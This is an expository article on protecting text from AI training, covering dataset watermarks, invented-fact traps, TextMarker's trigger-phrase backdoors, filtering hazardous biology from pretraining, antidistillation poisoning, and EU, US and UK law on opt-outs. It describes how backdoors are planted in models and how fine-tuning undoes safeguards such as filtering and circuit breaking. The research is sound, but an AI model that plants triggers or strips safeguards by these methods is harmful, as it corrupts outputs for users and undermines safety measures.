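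They could then ask the model about the pie. It gave the planted details 76.5% of the time, with a z-score of 15.8. (The score is positive here because it measures correct answers instead of loss.) Being able to test a model by asking it questions is the method's main advantage, because many commercial models return only text, not the probabilities needed to compute a loss.

The test was fairly favourable to the owner. The pie documents contained about 500,000 words and made up roughly half a percent of the text in the last stage before the trivia training. In ordinary pretraining, they would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. The trivia training also resembled the final test, whereas a commercial assistant goes through much more varied training.

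A chatbot that can search the web may answer questions about the pie by looking it up, so the owner has to test the model with search turned off or find out whether it used search.

Publishing falsehoods can also harm people who use a model trained on them. Someone who has scraped nothing may ask the model about Argentine desserts and get a false answer. Cui and colleagues argue that the falsehoods harm only unauthorised scrapers, since the page hides the documents from visitors, but this overlooks the model's users. An owner can limit the harm by inventing something trivial, and should certainly not invent a drug dosage.

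### A mark in the choice of words

An owner can also spread the mark through the whole text by having a language model paraphrase it. At each point in the paraphrase, a program uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into favoured and unfavoured ones, and the model chooses the favoured ones more often. Readers don't notice the mark, but a model trained on the paraphrase learns a slight preference for the same tokens.

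In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) test whether a model was trained on watermarked text by giving it the beginnings of watermarked passages and counting how often its top prediction is a token favoured by the owner's key. They repeat the count with many unused keys. If the owner's key ranks r-th among M keys, the false-alarm probability is r/M, as with random strings. Earlier versions of the test calculated this probability from a standard formula, but the researchers found that the result could be wrong because some combinations of model, text and key produce high scores by accident.

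In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was fine-tuned on ordinary text mixed with watermarked articles about invented events. The test for training on the watermarked articles worked perfectly when the model had seen enough of them, but was close to guessing at the lowest exposures, where they made up about 0.05% of the training data. A single author's share of a pretraining corpus is thousands of times smaller.

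Ordinary loss-based tests did at least as well in most of the settings. But they used comparison texts or other models trained with and without the articles, which a real owner would rarely have.

The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues needs the model's next-token predictions, which would be expensive to check one at a time through a commercial service. Other methods try to use only the model's ordinary answers. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test that looks for the owner's key in the text that a fine-tuned model writes. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) examines which pairs of words tend to occur together in the model's output.

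### Marks that make a model misbehave

*Watermarking Text Data on Large Language Models for Dataset Copyright Protection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes TextMarker, a method that uses a backdoor to mark datasets for classification tasks. The owner adds a trigger, such as the phrase "Less is more", to a few texts and gives them a wrong label. A model trained on these texts tends to give that label whenever the trigger appears, so the owner can check for the mark by looking only at the model's answers.

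In one test, a model judged how one sentence relates to another, and marking 0.01% of the training data was reportedly enough to detect that the data had been used. The model gave the planted label to 42.2% of the texts with the trigger, and the threshold for detection was 9.6%. That threshold looks too low, because the model got about 19% of ordinary texts wrong and the task has three labels. If its mistakes were evenly divided between the two wrong labels, it would give each one about 9.4% of the time without any backdoor. With a stricter threshold of 49.1%, the owner had to mark 0.1% of the data.

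Liu and colleagues report a negligible effect on the model's ordinary accuracy. But the model is trained to make errors on any text that contains the trigger, and some of their triggers are as common as a hash sign or the letter "a", so people who have never heard of the mark could cause these errors by accident. Authorized users of the dataset also get the wrong labels. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes such backdoors from clean-label watermarks, which change the labels as little as possible or not at all.

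Owners of most web text don't control its labels, since a trainer who wants labels usually adds them later. Further training can also weaken the mark. After extra fine-tuning on clean text, TextMarker's F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, fell from 89.9% to 76.3%.

### What the owner needs and what a trainer can remove

The table sets out what access each test requires, and how a trainer might remove the mark.

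| Mark | What the owner needs from the model | How a trainer could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Token probabilities | Delete strings that aren't words |
| Lookalike letters | Token probabilities | Change them back to ordinary letters |
| Copyright traps | Token probabilities | Remove repeated or hidden passages |
| Invented facts | Answers to questions, or token probabilities | Remove hidden passages, or facts that no other site mentions |
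| Favoured words (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | Next-token predictions | Paraphrase the text |
| TextMarker | Predicted labels | Train further on clean text |

Rewriting threatens most of these marks. In Graf and colleagues' test on web pages, rewriting removed nearly all random strings but kept most claims about companies, so invented facts should last longest. Even invented facts could be lost if they are in a hidden part of the page.

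A trainer can also interfere with the test after training. A company that returns only text prevents most of the tests in the table, and it could block questions about Heritage Pie once the owner's accusation became public. Wei and colleagues point out that token probabilities can sometimes be recovered from restricted services, but this takes extra work.

### What would a positive result establish?

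If the published mark ranks first among many thousands, the owner has strong evidence that the model trained on text containing the mark. But the trainer may not have taken that text from the owner's website. Somebody else may have copied the page, or the trainer may have bought the text from a company that collected it. The mark could also come from distillation, if the trainer used the output of another model that had learned it. An owner can narrow down the source by using a different mark in each place where the text appears, such as one for the public website and another for subscribers.

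Detecting the mark doesn't prove that the model learned much from the rest of the page, because a filter might have removed an article's main text and left the footer with the mark in it. It also doesn't show whether the use was unlawful. A negative result is even less informative, because the trainer may have removed the mark or the model may have seen too few copies to retain it.

Proof by extraction avoids some of these difficulties. If a model reproduces several paragraphs of a novel word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, and a judge can see the match without statistics. Zhang and colleagues accept both this and random marks as sound evidence of training. The *New York Times* used extracted text in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, a 127-page exhibit showed GPT-4 reproducing large parts of the newspaper's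 articles when given their opening sentences. Reisner's *AI's Memorization Crisis* reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale got Claude to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*.

Those books are among the most copied in the world. Extraction is unlikely to help someone whose essay appeared on one website, so a watermark would be more useful to them.

Some cases don't depend on the model's behaviour. Ertan and colleagues note that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's own admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model. Watermark evidence would be more useful against a developer that denies having used the text and has kept no record of its sources.

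## Could unlearnable text keep dangerous capabilities out of models?

So far, owners have used these methods to protect their own work or privacy, but they might also protect the public. Some published material could enable a language model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, yet scientists and security staff need to read it. Biology databases, journals and security researchers could try to publish this material in a form that people can use but models can't learn from.

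Nobody seems to have worked this idea out in detail or tested it on hazardous text. Li and colleagues come closest in their survey of unlearnable data. They point out that malicious groups could train models on public data for harmful purposes, and suggest using unlearnable data to control who can learn from it, but they don't describe how this would work.

The idea depends on four assumptions: the holders of the material cooperate, no unprotected copies exist elsewhere, the trainer leaves the protection in place, and a model that hasn't learned the material can't use it by reading it in a prompt.

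### Would the holders cooperate, and are there other copies?

A very large number of publishers would have to make their text unlearnable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep hazardous biology out of a model's training data by flagging every web document that contained at least two of 6,178 terms typical of papers on the subject. This flagged 8.4% of about 410 million documents, or some 35 million. Many were harmless, because the team preferred to flag too much, but the rest would still have come from a great many websites. A developer can filter out all of these documents at once, whereas unlearnable text requires each publisher to alter its own pages. If even one publisher of a fact declines, models can still learn it.

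Journals also can't recall papers that libraries and other websites have already copied. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on access to data about viruses, but only for newly created data. Even a new paper's findings soon appear elsewhere in other words, and ExpShield wouldn't affect those versions. For this reason, O'Brien's team had to train their filter on papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles.

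Much of the sensitive material in biology consists of genetic sequences rather than prose. Biologists analyse these sequences with software, including AI models, so a database that no model could learn from would be far less useful to them. Sequences also leave little room for harmless changes. But an owner could swap some three-letter genetic codes for others without changing the protein, because several codes can stand for the same building block. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such swaps as a way to watermark sequences, and they warn that a watermark must not reduce the quality of the data. It is unknown whether these swaps could make a sequence unlearnable.

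### Who would remove the protection?

How much the protection helps depends on who is training the model. A careful developer who wants to leave hazardous text out would need only a plain label identifying it. Protection that survives filtering and rewriting might keep a careless developer who scrapes everything from training a model that learns the text. A malicious trainer wants the text and has good reason to look for the protection and remove it.

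Hazardous material is a worse case for unlearnable text than novels or film reviews. It has fewer substitutes, so a malicious trainer will put more effort into it the more dangerous it is.

A malicious trainer could download an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and fine-tune it on a fairly small set of documents, rather than train a model from scratch. Because people can still read the protected text, they can also rewrite it in their own words.

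Protection could still deter people with little money or skill if it made usable data more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data, not computing power, may be the main obstacle to fine-tuning a model for harm. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating a set of relatively harmless biology documents and test questions. But nobody knows how much effort it takes to assemble a dangerous dataset, or how well fine-tuning on it would work.

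### Can the model simply read the text?

A model can use a text it hasn't learned if the text is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, based on the abstracts of biology papers, that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. Models trained on filtered data, and so with little knowledge of the subject, did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

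Text altered to be unlearnable would have the same weakness, because if people can still read it, models usually can too. Half of the raters who found TextCloak's questions fluent were language models. An owner could add a protection like Silent Guardian, which makes a model end its reply when the protected text is in its prompt, but this would also hinder a vaccine researcher who uses a model to read papers.

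O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, since anyone who can find the text with a search tool can read it without the model. That argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing when a person needs help understanding a paper or combining the contents of several.

### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

A developer can also remove hazardous text from the training data instead of altering it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list. For the weak filter, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents used in the last 50 billion tokens of training and kept those it judged harmless. Even when the classifier reviewed the flagged documents from all of training, filtering increased the total computation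 by only 0.83%.

They measured the results with questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The paper withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. Two models tested in the paper scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

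Many of the public questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers gave the right one 46% of the time. O'Brien's team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer correctly without being given the question. They also ran a harder version of the test, which never showed the model the four options together and instead checked which answer it gave the highest probability after the question. In the table, the last column is the average of four tests of general ability, and guessing would score 25% in the first two columns.

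| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options not shown | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The strong filter removed the model's entire advantage over guessing when the model wasn't shown the answer options. With the options shown, the strong filter removed only 42% of that advantage and the weak filter removed half. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar gap elsewhere in their results. General ability hardly changed.

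The unfiltered model knew little biology to begin with. It scored 36.3% on the harder version, compared with 46.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. That is only about 11 points above chance, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. This experiment can't rule out that a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in the data.

#### Fine-tuning afterwards

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted learning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

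If a model is trained on protected text, small changes to its weights could restore knowledge of that text. Filtering the text out before training leaves no such knowledge to restore, which is a strong reason to prefer filtering.

But 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. Filtering also didn't stop a model from using an abstract in its prompt. Circuit breaking did, and the two methods worked well together, but no combination of defenses stopped someone who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

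#### Training on false versions

One of their experiments comes close to the proposal for unlearnable text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers so that the content was wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the last stage of training. In one version, the errors were too subtle for a non-expert to notice. In the other, Claude changed the papers radically and filled them with references to high-school cell biology.

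The false papers worked no better than leaving the real ones out. On the multiple-choice test, they made the models slightly slower to learn from later fine-tuning, but on other tests they often raised the biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biology-like text made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing. They had expected better results because a smaller trial at Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs with invented documents.

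Suppressing a capability with unlearnable text would be harder than with these papers, because unlearnable text has to stay true for human readers. If papers with deliberately false content couldn't reliably suppress a model's score, papers that keep the correct content in readable form seem unlikely to do better. But a method that searches for damaging changes, like TextCloak, might find some that Claude's rewriting missed.

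#### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering works better for some capabilities than for others. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, such as facts about particular viruses. A willingness to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request doesn't depend on such facts.

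### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Writing software that exploits a security flaw is more a skill than a set of facts, and a recent release suggests that this skill is hard to filter out. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed security-related material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

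Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody was training it to attack anything. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the two causes the company found: security material was mixed into the general training text, and some of the reinforcement learning tasks were about security. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, along with the source code and a short hint, and counted how many it could exploit within three attempts.

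| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

According to figures from Maier and from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% failed by the version trained on everything. But removing the security material took away only 17% of that version's 57-point improvement over Kimi K3.

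The rest presumably came from getting better at general programming. A model that can find and repair an ordinary bug has many of the skills needed to exploit one. The new model also builds on Kimi K3, so it probably retained anything Kimi K3 had learned about security.

If removing the material altogether achieves so little, making it unlearnable is unlikely to achieve more. Even if security researchers protected every report they publish, models would still learn most of the skill from ordinary code. Protecting the reports would also make models less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that few people examine, but a model that has learned nothing from past flaws will be worse at finding new ones.

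### Restricting access to the data

Filtering depends on the developer, and someone else can later train the model on the removed data. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect complex organisms, from fungi to humans, out of the training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But the exclusion was of limited use because the sequences were still public. When several of the same researchers fine-tuned the model on sequences from human viruses, it got better at predicting others it hadn't seen.

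They therefore propose controlling the most dangerous data before anyone can train on it. Their scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
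| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval for a particular use |
| 4 | What makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

At the upper two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that have passed a check can leave. OpenSAFELY, in England, already lets researchers study health records this way. Approved scientists can use the real data with ordinary software, whereas unlearnable data would be spoiled for their models too. People without permission never get a copy of the data that they could try to clean up.

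The scheme includes watermarks to trace leaks, and decoys, which are false records that reveal a theft when someone opens or uses them. It doesn't include unlearnable data. An honest researcher may use a decoy by mistake, a risk that applies to altered data in general.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data could also make open models safer to release, since fewer people would have what they need to fine-tune them for harm. This fits the view in *Deep Ignorance* that getting good data is the main obstacle. But the controls have drawbacks, because secure computers large enough to train AI models are expensive and US committees that decide on access to human genetic data can take months. Bloomfield's group wants deadlines, a right of appeal, and an exception for viruses causing a serious outbreak. They admit that their levels are partly based on a guess about which data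 gives models which abilities. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect.

Developers can also give different users different levels of access to a model. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends removing one category of content from pretraining data and having models refuse to discuss it with almost anyone. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get help with a second category, and everyone could get help with the rest. Similar identity checks exist in neighbouring fields, but AI companies haven't yet adopted them systematically for biology.

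### Canary strings

An author who only needs careful developers to leave a document out of training data can add a canary string, a long random code that means "do not train on this". Creators of AI benchmarks use these strings to keep their test questions out of training data. A developer can search for the string and drop every document that contains it, which takes about as little computation as searching for a list of terms. The string stays in any exact copy of the document, whereas a request on a website applies only to that site.

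A paraphrase would usually lose the canary string, so developers have to look for the string before they let a model rewrite the text. Canary strings are also a poor choice for really dangerous material, because if many documents carried the same public string, anyone could search for it to find them. Benchmark questions don't have this problem, because finding them does little harm.

### Making harmful behaviour hard to learn

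Another approach leaves the text alone and changes how the model trains. Security vectors apply Huang and colleagues' idea, that a model learns little from an example it already gets right, to harmful behaviour. They are meant for fine-tuning:

1. The developer trains a small removable addition to the model, similar to a LoRA adapter, that makes it give harmful answers.
2. The developer keeps the addition switched on during fine-tuning. If the new data contains harmful answers, the model already predicts them well, so they hardly change its original weights.
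3. The developer removes the addition, and the model goes back to its normal behaviour with whatever harmless skills it has learned.

This could help a company that fine-tunes its models on customer data, because the company controls the training. It also deals with behaviour, where filtering seems to be weakest. But someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without the addition.

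### When the data owner is an AI developer

AI developers are data owners too, because others can train on the text their models produce. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a more capable teacher model. The most useful outputs include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working the teacher writes before its final answer.

Distillation matters for dangerous capabilities because a student may pick up a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, note that distilled models often don't inherit a teacher's resistance to attempts to get harmful answers out of it. Developers also have a commercial reason to object to distillation, since it lets competitors copy expensive work cheaply.

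#### Who has been distilling whom?

The best-known accusation concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model did very well on reasoning tests in early 2025. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), critics alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of American models. Later publications rebutted this, but the allegations resurfaced in 2026 in documents from Anthropic, Google and others.

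Kimi K3 has also been suspected of distillation. It scored close to leading Western models on popular tests but did much worse in mathematics and in an independent British test of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* presents these gaps as a possible sign of distillation. They are weak evidence, because a company that had focused on the popular tests would get the same pattern without distillation. The article also notes that American supporters of open-weight models increasingly regard distillation as legitimate, so the dispute is partly about whether it is wrong.

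#### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues try to make a teacher model's reasoning useless to a student model while keeping it useful to everyone else. Their method changes how the teacher chooses each token, rather than editing the finished text, using a small proxy model in place of the unknown student.

Ideally, the method would measure how much worse the proxy gets at a task, such as mathematics, after one step of training on each possible next token. There are tens of thousands of possible tokens, so this would take far too long. For a small training step, though, the increase in the proxy's loss ℓ on the task is proportional to

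$$\nabla\ell(\theta_P)\cdot\nabla\log p(x;\theta_P)\approx\frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\varepsilon\nabla\ell)-\log p(x;\theta_P)}{\varepsilon}=\hat\Delta(x)$$

Here θ<sub>P</sub> are the proxy's weights, x is a possible next token and ε is a very small number. The expression on the right compares two copies of the proxy, one normal and one with its weights moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at mathematics. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the normal copy does, training on that token should push a student in that same direction. Comparing the two copies gives a value for every possible next token at once.

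The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(x)+\lambda\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

where p<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the poison. Suppose that τ is 1 and the teacher would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ̂ is −0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their weights become 0.6e<sup>−0.2</sup> = 0.49 and 0.4e<sup>0.5</sup> = 0.66. The second token now has a 57% chance. Both choices were plausible to begin with, so the reasoning may still make sense to a reader.

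In the main experiment, the teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student had about 3 billion each but came from different model families. With the poison, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but distilling its reasoning into the student left the student worse than before. Making the teacher's choices more random could also harm the student, but only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

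An AI developer is in a better position than an author who publishes an essay once, because it produces new text with every reply and can switch to a better method later. But it can't change the answers that others have already collected.

#### What it costs users

The teacher has to run both copies of the proxy for every token, so each answer takes more computation. The method can also disrupt the teacher's reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which a model using the method was asked a question in English and switched to another language partway through its reasoning. A model can reason incoherently and still get the right answer, so a test that checks only the answers misses this damage. Users who want to follow the reasoning, perhaps to find a mistake, will have a harder time.

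Later methods try to reduce these side effects. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. On MMLU-Pro, students trained on the rewritten reasoning scored about 10%, close to guessing. In the same experiments, antidistillation sampling and another earlier method, DOGe, made the teacher itself less accurate. Another weakness is that a trainer may notice poisoned reasoning and discard it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to prevent this by changing only a few influential parts of the reasoning and leaving the rest coherent.

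#### Training the student further

All these tests measured the student right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a serious competitor would then train the student with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

The poison worked at first, but after reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered reasoning, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest version did lasting damage, but it also cut the teacher's performance by 86%, which would make the teacher useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for most companies.

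The student model in this test had only half a billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. Reinforcement learning also needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. It probably couldn't fill in missing facts about a virus in the same way, so the result is weaker evidence about text that is valuable for its facts.

The big American developers currently rely on a simpler defence. They hide most of their models' reasoning and show users a summary. Javaheri and colleagues found that this didn't help much either, because student models could learn nearly as well from reasoning that another model had reconstructed from the summaries. A developer could also leave more out of the answers, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that a competitor would want to copy.

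## What does the law say about consent, and do these methods have legal force?

A protection that a trainer can remove in minutes would still be useful if removing it were illegal. Whether removal is illegal depends partly on whether the trainer needed the owner's consent. In the European Union, a trainer may generally copy lawfully accessible text unless the owner has objected in a suitable form. American courts decide whether the copying was fair use, and the owner's objection has little effect on that decision.

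### European Union: allowed unless the owner objects

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable statement for material online. They can't opt out of Article 3's separate exception for scientific research.

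Lawyers disagree about whether training a generative model counts as mining. In the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of using its news articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), who advises the judges, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* in November 2026. He considers the questions about training hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. A data watermark might have supplied that evidence. Szpunar answers the questions anyway and concludes that the mining exception generally covers training. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, and he describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional.

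Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, goes further and argues that training is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns instead of fixing the author's expression. That argument is harder to make for memorised text. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes a German ruling that lyrics retained in a trained model are copies, and that the mining exception does not cover them because keeping them serves no further analysis. If other courts agree, the law will treat memorising a text differently from learning a pattern. It would then support an owner who only wants to prevent memorisation, as ExpShield tries to do, even if she had not opted out.

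#### What counts as an objection?

Courts have disagreed about how an owner must word and publish a reservation. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares Dutch and Danish rulings with one from Hamburg, where the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles training datasets. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) explains why the Hamburg court rejected a photo agency's opt-out. Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) gives the details of Szpunar's position.

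| Source | Date | Does the reservation count? |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | Only if automated systems can detect and process it in practice |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy can be enough |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | A ban in ordinary language on the agency's website was not machine-readable |
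| Szpunar's opinion | November 2026 | robots.txt counts, and terms of use may count if current crawlers reliably understand them |

The Dutch and Danish cases did not concern AI training. In Hamburg, Kneschke would have lost even with a valid opt-out, because the court held that LAION could rely on the research exception. According to a summary of *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, the case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

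Under Szpunar's test, what counts as a valid reservation would change as technology improves. A sentence in the terms of use that crawlers could not interpret a few years ago may become valid once they use language models to read it. Until the Court of Justice rules, though, an owner is safer with robots.txt than with such a sentence.

A cloak, meaning any alteration intended to keep a model from learning a text, is unlikely to count as a reservation by itself. The directive requires an express reservation, and nobody can tell what the owner wants from an invisible character inside a word. A canary string is closer to an express reservation because it has a recognised meaning.

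#### The AI Act and data protection

As Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains, Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and obeying opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of their training content. The Act's preamble states that the copyright duty applies wherever the training takes place. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

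A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Its signatories commit to obeying machine-readable opt-outs that European or international standards bodies have adopted, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. The Commission also plans to list generally agreed opt-out methods. It plans to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. In October 2026, Creative Commons still complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was no agreed standard.

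The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people a text describes, whoever wrote it. A developer who trains on personal data needs a legal basis, and AI companies usually rely on legitimate interest. The interest must be genuine, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can meet this test, depending on the case. In May 2025 a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

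People can object to such processing on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The rules for health data are stricter and often require explicit consent. But a patient has to know which company holds her record before she can object. Deleting the record from a dataset also doesn't remove what a finished model has learned from it.

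### United States: fair use needs no consent

American copyright law has no opt-out for training. Courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Fair use is lawful even when the owner has refused permission.

Two federal judges in California ruled on generative models within days of each other in June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement was approved in July 2026, and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Anthropic had already won on training and paid to settle claims about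 how it got the books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He also wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Other authors may win with better evidence.

The first appeal ruling came on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a decision that this was not fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the judges thought familiar copyright law settled the dispute, because Ross had used the headnotes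 to build a competing product.

Commentators disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing for a group that represents copyright holders, also expects it to affect generative models. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, criticises the court for its treatment of fair use and for holding that copyright protected the headnotes. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's tool did not generate text, used summaries with little creative content, and competed more directly with its source than a chatbot does. These differences give chatbot makers good grounds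 to argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them.

If licensing markets become decisive in fair-use cases, owners may gain more from offering a licence than from refusing one. Refusing does little to help them in such a case, but a published price and a few paying customers would be evidence of a market that unlicensed training could harm.

### United Kingdom: reform without a settled direction

British law has an exception for computer analysis of lawfully accessible works, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an EU-style exception for commercial training, with an opt-out. Writers, musicians and publishers strongly opposed it, and by the time the government published its report on the subject in March 2026, it no longer had a preferred option.

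A commercial trainer who copies protected text in Britain without permission therefore takes a legal risk, but training abroad avoids much of it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. The Munich court ruled differently on lyrics, but it considered a different model under different laws.

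### Which signals do crawlers obey?

The oldest opt-out signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers may fetch. A site can block individual crawlers by name, but if it objects to AI training, it has to keep adding new ones. It also can't easily allow one use and forbid another, so blocking a crawler to keep its text out of training may also reduce its search traffic.

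The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on a better vocabulary for nearly two years. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the IETF's working group is close to agreeing on a definition of AI training but still disagrees about other uses, such as fetching pages to answer a question.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee proposed a shortcut. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, describes a new name that a site can put in an ordinary robots.txt file to address all AI trainers at once. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, gives the draft's own example, which opts out a whole site except for its press kit:

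```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
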